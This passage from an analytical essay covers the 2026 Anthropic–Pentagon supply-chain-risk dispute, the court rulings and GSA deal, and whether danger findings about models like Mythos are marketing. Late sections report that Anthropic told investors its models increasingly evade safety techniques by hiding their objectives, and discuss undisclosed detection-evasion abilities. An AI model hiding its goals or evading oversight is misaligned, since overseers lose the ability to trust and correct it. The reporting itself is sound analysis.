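The formal justification came afterward. Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Michael argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the department would rely on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He later told CNBC that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armor, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'*.

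The formal notice was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said it applied only to contractors' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Microsoft kept offering Claude to its other customers.

Even so, the label threatened far more than Anthropic's $200 million award. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about it, and Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. A company that had publicized danger mainly to win defense sales would have had a strong reason to give in. But refusing had some commercial benefit. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, according to Harris and Cho.

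### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, which different courts review. Anthropic sued over both on March 9.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
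| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Status in late November | Struck down | In force |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the designation violated the law the government used to justify it, which Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether the government could trust Anthropic.

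Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Even if upheld, Lin's ruling would not make the Pentagon return as a customer, because she held that it was free to choose its own AI supplier.

The appeals court had signaled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges traced Hegseth's decision to a refusal by Anthropic in their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they did not want to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology" during a war. The military's need for AI therefore helped the Pentagon's case for excluding one of its best suppliers.

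In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation.

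Anthropic had argued that the law required evidence of malice. The majority disagreed and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also accepted that the war with Iran justified acting quickly. On free speech, it concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

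The firm thought this reasoning went too far. It asked whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection. The evidence about refusals also looks weak. In one case the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The refusals may have come from bioweapons filters, which a disease agency is likely to trigger. If so, a safeguard adopted because of a finding of dangerous capabilities helped the government argue that Claude was unreliable.

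Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but that argument would support the majority, so the summary has presumably dropped a "not". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are.

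### The rehearing request

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They pointed out that only this court can review such designations, so no other court could correct a mistake (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

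On November 18, the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided as of November 20. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products, and contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it if told to.

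### Evidence that capability still counted

Pentagon officials called Anthropic a threat but kept negotiating with it because, as one had told Axios, "these guys are that good". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Amodei mentioned the talks publicly the next day, and Michael then posted on X that there was no active negotiation.

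Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the military found Claude useful, since he could hardly have called it essential otherwise. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran campaign.

All of this began before the Mythos announcement, so it is evidence that the Pentagon valued Claude's general ability but is little evidence of the effect of a danger finding. Michael's remarks in May are more relevant. He told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government had to handle, because of its particular ability to find and patch flaws. He said at a conference that month that agencies would use Mythos and OpenAI's models to repair their own systems. He still ruled out Anthropic as a vendor.

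Separating the model from its maker was convenient for the Pentagon because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos at the time. Anthropic told Lin's court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. An agency could therefore use the model without making a purchase that contradicted the Pentagon's position.

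Michael also expected similar models from Google, xAI and others soon, and called Mythos "the first of many". If he was right, the Pentagon could wait for a supplier that accepted its terms. Representative Jim Himes, speaking at the same conference, thought a long conflict with Anthropic could become a "massive liability" for national security.

### The move off Claude

Michael said that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the targeting system that had relied on Claude, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon already had agreements to use several rivals' models on its classified networks.

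Michael said soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to describe the change as a success, and he offered no test results. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect the system to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

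Michael thought the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it, since the leading developer could change every month. A buyer with several suppliers can also more easily reject one supplier's terms.

*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. He repeated his position on CNBC on November 20, the day after Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. In a transcript excerpt reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026), he said the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms of service did not allow battlefield management or weapons development.

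Those two uses differ from the exceptions at the center of the dispute. Lin had found that the Pentagon's version of the terms was much more permissive, so Michael may have been describing the terms that Anthropic offers ordinary businesses, including defense contractors. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work. His answer did not rule out other uses, such as testing Mythos.

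### The October agreement for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies, unlike the Pentagon, expanded their work with Anthropic. A new agreement with the General Services Administration lets federal, state and local governments buy Claude at a 40 percent discount with no minimum purchase, replacing an earlier offer of access for $1 per user. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that about 500 government organizations used Claude and that weekly users of its government version had grown about eightfold since February, the month Trump told agencies to stop using Claude.

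These are Anthropic's own figures, and the number of users in February may have been small. The company also estimated that the agreement would save the government $1 billion. At a 40 percent discount, saving that much would mean paying Anthropic about $1.5 billion, hundreds of times what the Pentagon had obligated under its 2025 award. But agencies haven't committed to buying anything, and the purchasing agency gave no end date for the agreement, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

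The agreement covers unclassified work, from administration to software development, and does not change the Pentagon's designation, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The health department also planned to buy Claude without competitive bidding, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). These look like ordinary purchases of a capable model.

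### Why a danger finding was not enough

Defense buyers judge both what a model can do and whether they will control how it is used. Findings like those in Anthropic's report on Mythos are evidence only of capability. The Pentagon already thought highly of Claude and had permission to use it for hacking, so proof that a newer model hacked far better did nothing to resolve the dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most civilian agencies gave up little by accepting those limits, because they have no weapons.

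Lin's findings support a different explanation, that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for arguing in public and might have accepted the two limits if the company had kept quiet. The "very close" email fits that account, as does the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, which OpenAI said would prevent domestic spying. If Lin is right, the case is weaker evidence of how much control defense buyers normally demand. Either way, the Pentagon had no doubts about Claude's ability that a finding of dangerous capabilities could have resolved.

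Finding that a model is dangerous may even make control matter more. If a model can break into almost any system, a buyer that distrusts the developer or can't predict the model has more to lose. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when the supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

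*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court in November not to rehear the case. The think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose as part of the argument for keeping the company out of the Pentagon.

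## How danger findings shown to agencies differ from criti-hype aimed at the public

Supporters of the Pentagon have cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier models as a reason to keep the company out. Other critics treat the same warnings as advertising, which some of them call criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a February 2021 essay titled *You're Doing It Wrong*. House of Ethics, a website that applies the idea to generative AI, describes it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

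### Criti-hype and fear-based marketing

Criti-hype spreads through people who don't work for the company. A company claims that its technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a journalist or academic accepts the claim and warns about what the technology will do to society. The warning reaches people who would have ignored an advertisement, and they may find the claim more credible because it comes from a critic. Belshaw connects criti-hype to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg sells investors an overblown account of how well Meta can make people buy things. On that view, critics who warn about Meta's power over its users' minds are helping Zuckerberg sell that account.

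Several people have applied the idea of criti-hype to AI. In a post, Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay and summarized it as a critique of work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". The hosts of a Vice podcast introduced Vinsel by listing fears about social media, genetics and AI, and remarked that people say these things could ruin us all "when they're selling something". House of Ethics goes further and calls criti-hype a business model fueled by fear.

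Vinsel was writing about outside critics, but Anthropic issued the warning about Mythos itself, so its critics usually accuse it of fear-based marketing instead. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that warning about the model while restricting it to a few organizations was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on your head and "will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in fewer hands.

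Altman was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was offering its own restricted cyber model to government defenders that month. His $100 million figure also matches the value of the free use that Anthropic was giving to organizations that searched for flaws, although they would have to pay once it ran out. But he had a point that the warning could help sell the model, since a bank that fears attackers with a model like Mythos has a reason to get Mythos first. His bomb comparison fits the NSA less well, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks might want the model as a weapon.

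Some people without a competing product took the warning seriously. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, said that Mythos's hacking abilities required urgent international cooperation, according to a headline in Fortune. David Sacks, who often accuses Anthropic of scare tactics, thought this warning was mostly real. Criti-hype requires an inflated claim, and a true warning can also be good marketing, so Altman's remark about how well the warning sold the model doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated.

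### What danger means to each audience

Investors are a third audience for these warnings, and they have far more money at stake in AI developers than agencies have spent on models. The table compares the three audiences.

| | General public | Investors | Defense and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What danger means to them | Mostly a cost | A legal and political risk, or a sign of a strong product | A useful ability, or a threat from others who have it |
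| Whether they can test the claim | Rarely | Rarely | The most skilled can |
| What they see | Blog posts, system cards, news | The same, plus a prospectus | The same, plus private briefings |
| What exaggeration could gain | Attention, political influence | A higher share price | A trial of the model, support for a budget |
| What exposure could cost | Trust | Lawsuits, a lower share price | A customer |

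Most people have no use for a chatbot's skill at breaking into computers. A developer profits from their alarm only if they conclude that a model good at hacking must also be good at the things they need. An agency that conducts cyberattacks does not need to draw that conclusion because it wants the dangerous ability itself.

The biggest difference is that an agency can test a developer's claims itself. A member of the public who reads that a model found thousands of software flaws has to trust the developer or wait for independent testers. The NSA can run the model on a program whose flaws the agency already knows and count how many the model finds. Exaggerating to such a buyer might get the developer a trial but probably not lasting use. A trial can still be valuable, because it gets the model onto a classified network and lets the developer's staff learn what the agency needs.

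Secrecy weakens the penalty for exaggeration. A newspaper that discovers a developer inflated a result can publish the story, but if the NSA discovers it, the evidence is probably classified, and the agency has little reason to embarrass a company it may need later. The developer could lose one customer and keep its public reputation. Outsiders therefore can't infer from an agency's silence that a claim held up, though the agency's continued use of the model is better evidence.

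Agencies also share the public's worry about models that disobey. An agency may want a model that can attack a foreign network, but not one that attacks the wrong network or hides what it is doing. Findings about disobedience are therefore poor selling points for either audience, while findings about skill can attract an agency and frighten the public. The Pentagon's lawyers treated the unpredictability of models as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

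### Threat inflation and expert buyers

Even expert buyers can buy too much. Political scientists call claims that make a danger look larger than the evidence supports "threat inflation." Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, applied the term to computer security in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), fifteen years before Mythos. They complained of "a steady drumbeat of alarmist rhetoric" from Washington, citing as an example Senator Carl Levin's statement that cyberattacks could be devastating.

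Brito and Watkins objected mainly that the public could not verify the threat. In a passage that the blogger Michael Wolraich quoted, they warned that a "cyber-industrial complex" was emerging, which might both sell the government security products and "drum up demand for them". According to its abstract, the version they published in a Harvard law journal compared warnings about cyberattacks to claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and to the "bomber gap" of the late 1950s.

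The bomber gap is the more useful comparison because the government's own experts made the mistake. In the mid-1950s, US Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range bombers than the United States. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane later showed that the Soviets had built far fewer. The Air Force knew a great deal about bombers but little about how many the Soviets were building. It also wanted money for its own bombers, so an alarming estimate helped it. Congress, which paid for the bombers, could not check the estimate.

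Demand for defense against AI has the same weakness. The NSA can measure how well Mythos hacks, but it can't test how soon China will have an equally capable model or what Chinese hackers will do with it. Exaggeration is therefore harder to catch when an agency wants a model because others will have one. That agency has to rely on a forecast, whereas an agency that wants a model for its own operations can check most of what it needs to know.

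Anthropic's best-known forecast doesn't seem to exaggerate the danger. Jack Clark expected Chinese open-weight models to need at least a year to match Mythos, and a company trying to frighten officials into hurrying would have had reason to predict a shorter lead. UK AISI later found the best open-weight models only months behind the leading closed ones, though the two estimates aren't directly comparable because Clark was talking about one unusually strong model.

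Officials can also repeat a developer's findings to people who know less. Sutton cited Google's report on hackers misusing Gemini when he told a House committee that the Pentagon urgently needed frontier AI. The Pentagon could test Gemini, but most members of Congress could not judge how much the misuse had helped the hackers. An agency that wants a larger budget has some reason to repeat a developer's inflated claim without correcting it.

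*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that the topic deserved debate but that Brito and Watkins's conclusions were wrong. Later events supported both sides to some extent. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 20 million people. The threat was therefore serious, but it mostly took the form of spying and theft rather than the destruction that the most alarming speeches had predicted.

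According to the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2012), communication scholar Sean Lawson developed the idea further by documenting the growing use of "cyber-doom" scenarios in policy debates. The same post describes its author's broader framework for studying technology panics, which builds on Brito and Watkins's work.

The public has better evidence about AI hacking than it had about cyberattacks in 2011. Researchers have published tests such as ExploitBench, and UK AISI has reported how often models completed its simulated attacks. But in the United States, the NSA's benchmark is classified and CAISI has stopped publishing its results, so Brito and Watkins's complaint about claims that only the government can verify applies again.

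### How much government money is at stake

If agency sales lead developers to overstate danger, those sales should matter to their business. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025. The Pentagon obligated roughly $2 million under its award to OpenAI that year, or about 0.01 percent of that revenue. If it spent the full $200 million over the two years to June 2027, OpenAI would receive an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.5 percent.

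Any temptation for Anthropic to exaggerate for the sake of its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, was much stronger when it won the award in July 2025 than when it announced Mythos. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), so the same sum would have been about 0.25 percent.

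Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document that US companies file before their first public offering, became public on October 26. The company disclosed that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report published by Mint. One percent of its 2025 revenue would be $46 million. Mowshowitz put its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 at $35 billion, one percent of which would be $350 million.

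Either limit is far above the $2 million obligated in the Pentagon award, so the prospectus is consistent with sales that the public contract records don't show, possibly including intelligence work. The figure might also leave out some government use, because agencies can get Claude through Palantir or a cloud company, and Anthropic may count that money as revenue from its partner. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

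Commercial customers matter more to Anthropic's revenue than government agencies do. ITPro reports that its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months, or 5 percent each on average. Losing one customer of that size would cost the company several times as much as losing all its government contracts. A warning that made one large company nervous about using Claude could easily cost Anthropic more than it would gain by impressing an agency.

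Government sales may grow. Anthropic's October agreement for unclassified work implies roughly $1.5 billion in spending, but even if agencies spent all of it in one year, it would be only about 2 percent of the company's annualized revenue that month. Interest in dangerous abilities would explain little of that spending.

### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Investors offered Anthropic much more money than agencies did. The company sold most of the 980 million shares in its public offering at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. With private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the total was more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is more than 500 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. If Anthropic believed that danger sells, it had the most to gain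 by exaggerating danger in its prospectus.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages covered threats to the company's business. Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures that a company preparing to go public had ever made.

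Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling models as routine. The two judgments are compatible because Nolan was comparing the filing with what ordinary companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but the prospectus did not lead with that estimate.

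Companies also list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over important ones left out, so the warnings are weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. But Anthropic could lawfully have emphasized danger more and, by Mowshowitz's account, chose to sound as much like a normal company as it could. That counts against the idea that it thinks alarm is its best argument to the people with the most money.

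One part of the filing resembles criti-hype, because investors who read about the risk it describes also learn how capable Anthropic thinks its product is. Anthropic warned that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could damage future models. Mowshowitz says that having AI improve AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

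Anthropic presented a hacking case differently to two audiences. In its prospectus, it told investors about a September 2025 incident as an example of misuse it might fail to prevent. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to try to get into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Months earlier, in his public argument with the Pentagon, Amodei had mentioned shutting down Chinese state-sponsored attacks, probably including this one, as proof of Anthropic's loyalty. The facts may have been the same both times, so a developer can use a finding for different purposes without exaggerating it.

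### Political gains and losses

A developer might want political support from the government as well as revenue. An official accused Anthropic of using Mythos to find "friendly ears", and friends in the White House could help a developer more than a contract would. In June, officials who had met Amodei about Mythos in April pressed for an end to the export controls. Their help may be the largest benefit that any developer has received from a danger finding, though they might have helped anyway for the sake of the banks and agencies that used the models.

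The finding probably also contributed to Anthropic's need for that help. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to intervene after companies spent so much on something powerful enough to scare people. He predicted the two sides would soon make up, then have the same fight six weeks later. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order, which would cost it billions.

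Some critics suspect that developers want more regulation because large companies can afford the paperwork and small competitors can't. Jensen Huang made this kind of accusation against Amodei, and Altman's remark about keeping AI in fewer hands is similar. The government's move toward reviewing models before release after Mythos is consistent with this suspicion, but the review is voluntary and Trump has rejected most calls for stricter rules. A developer hoping to burden its competitors by raising alarm would have gained little so far.

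Anthropic told investors that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, visa decisions affecting its employees and unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, according to a Politico report relayed by Newsbeast, a Greek news site. It also warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Since Anthropic worries that its warnings could lose it government contracts, it is unlikely to be exaggerating them to win contracts.

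### Whether outside tests found exaggeration

Outside tests largely confirmed Anthropic's claims about Mythos's ability to build exploits and complete simulated attacks. Reviewers' disagreements with the model's findings were mainly about how severe the flaws were.

Outside tests best support the results that offensive agencies care about most, such as the number of working exploits. If the hope of selling to those agencies had led Anthropic to exaggerate, the inflation should have been in those results. Instead, it was in the severity ratings, which matter mostly to people deciding which flaws to fix first. Claude produced the inflated ratings, and Anthropic published figures showing how often human reviewers disagreed with them. This looks more like a model's bad judgment than a deliberate attempt to mislead a customer, though Anthropic still benefited from the larger numbers in its headlines.

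There are no public results on whether Mythos can avoid detection, an ability that an agency would value greatly. A developer could exaggerate this ability in a classified briefing without anyone outside the government finding out, so only the agency's own testers could correct the claim.

OpenAI's "High" rating for biology in 2025 may have overstated the danger, but a company that fears lawsuits or public blame has reason to choose a cautious rating whether or not it hopes to sell to biodefense agencies.

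### Reasons to keep a dangerous ability quiet

Selling to agencies could push a developer to say less publicly about what its model can do. An agency that plans to use the model against foreign networks would rather its targets didn't know its abilities. If the developer published a detailed account of a new method for getting past security software, defenders in Russia or China could prepare for it. A developer that wanted to keep the agency as a customer would have a reason to leave that account out of its system card, or to describe the ability in general terms.

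A seller also has to convince the Pentagon that its model is reliable. In 2025 Anthropic promoted its award mainly by describing Claude as safe and steerable. A finding that a model deceives its operators would undermine that pitch. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions.

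There is no public evidence that a developer has withheld a finding at an agency's request. But outsiders can catch overstatement much more easily than understatement. Other testers can check an ability that Anthropic claims a model has, but they may never think to look for one it hasn't disclosed. So although outsiders have found few exaggerations, the published findings may not be a fair account of what the models can do.

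Developers already have a reason to understate danger, whoever their customers are, because safeguards and restricted releases cost money. Having classified customers would give a developer another reason and make it harder for the public to find out.

### The Mythos finding and its two audiences

Anthropic's April announcement is the best test of how much the audience matters, because the public and most government officials learned at the same time that the model had found thousands of zero-days. The public could do little to check the claim while Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws, so Altman could plausibly call the warning marketing.

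The NSA could run its own tests. If Anthropic had greatly exaggerated Mythos's skill, those tests would probably have exposed it, and the agency would have lost interest. The agency reportedly expanded its use of the model. That evidence comes from unnamed sources, and a shortage of chips that could run rival models may have kept the NSA using Mythos longer than its performance justified. The expanded use is still good evidence that Anthropic's claim held up under this buyer's testing, which criti-hype isn't designed to do.

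The Treasury and the Energy Department, civilian agencies that asked for access in April, wanted Mythos for defense, and nobody has reported that they tested it before asking. They may have heard more in briefings than the public did, but they were acting mainly on Anthropic's account of what the model could do and on their fear that others would soon have something similar. Their position was closer to that of Altman's bomb-shelter customer than to the NSA's.

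Officials then passed the warning on. Treasury Secretary Bessent advised Wall Street executives to use Mythos on their own systems. This was close to the process Vinsel described, in which people outside a company spread its claims and make them more believable. Bessent could consult the government's own testers, which most journalists can't, and the model's hacking skill was real. But the bankers had to trust officials who were relying on someone else's tests, so a bank that had never tried the model would have been among the last to find out if Anthropic had inflated its claims.
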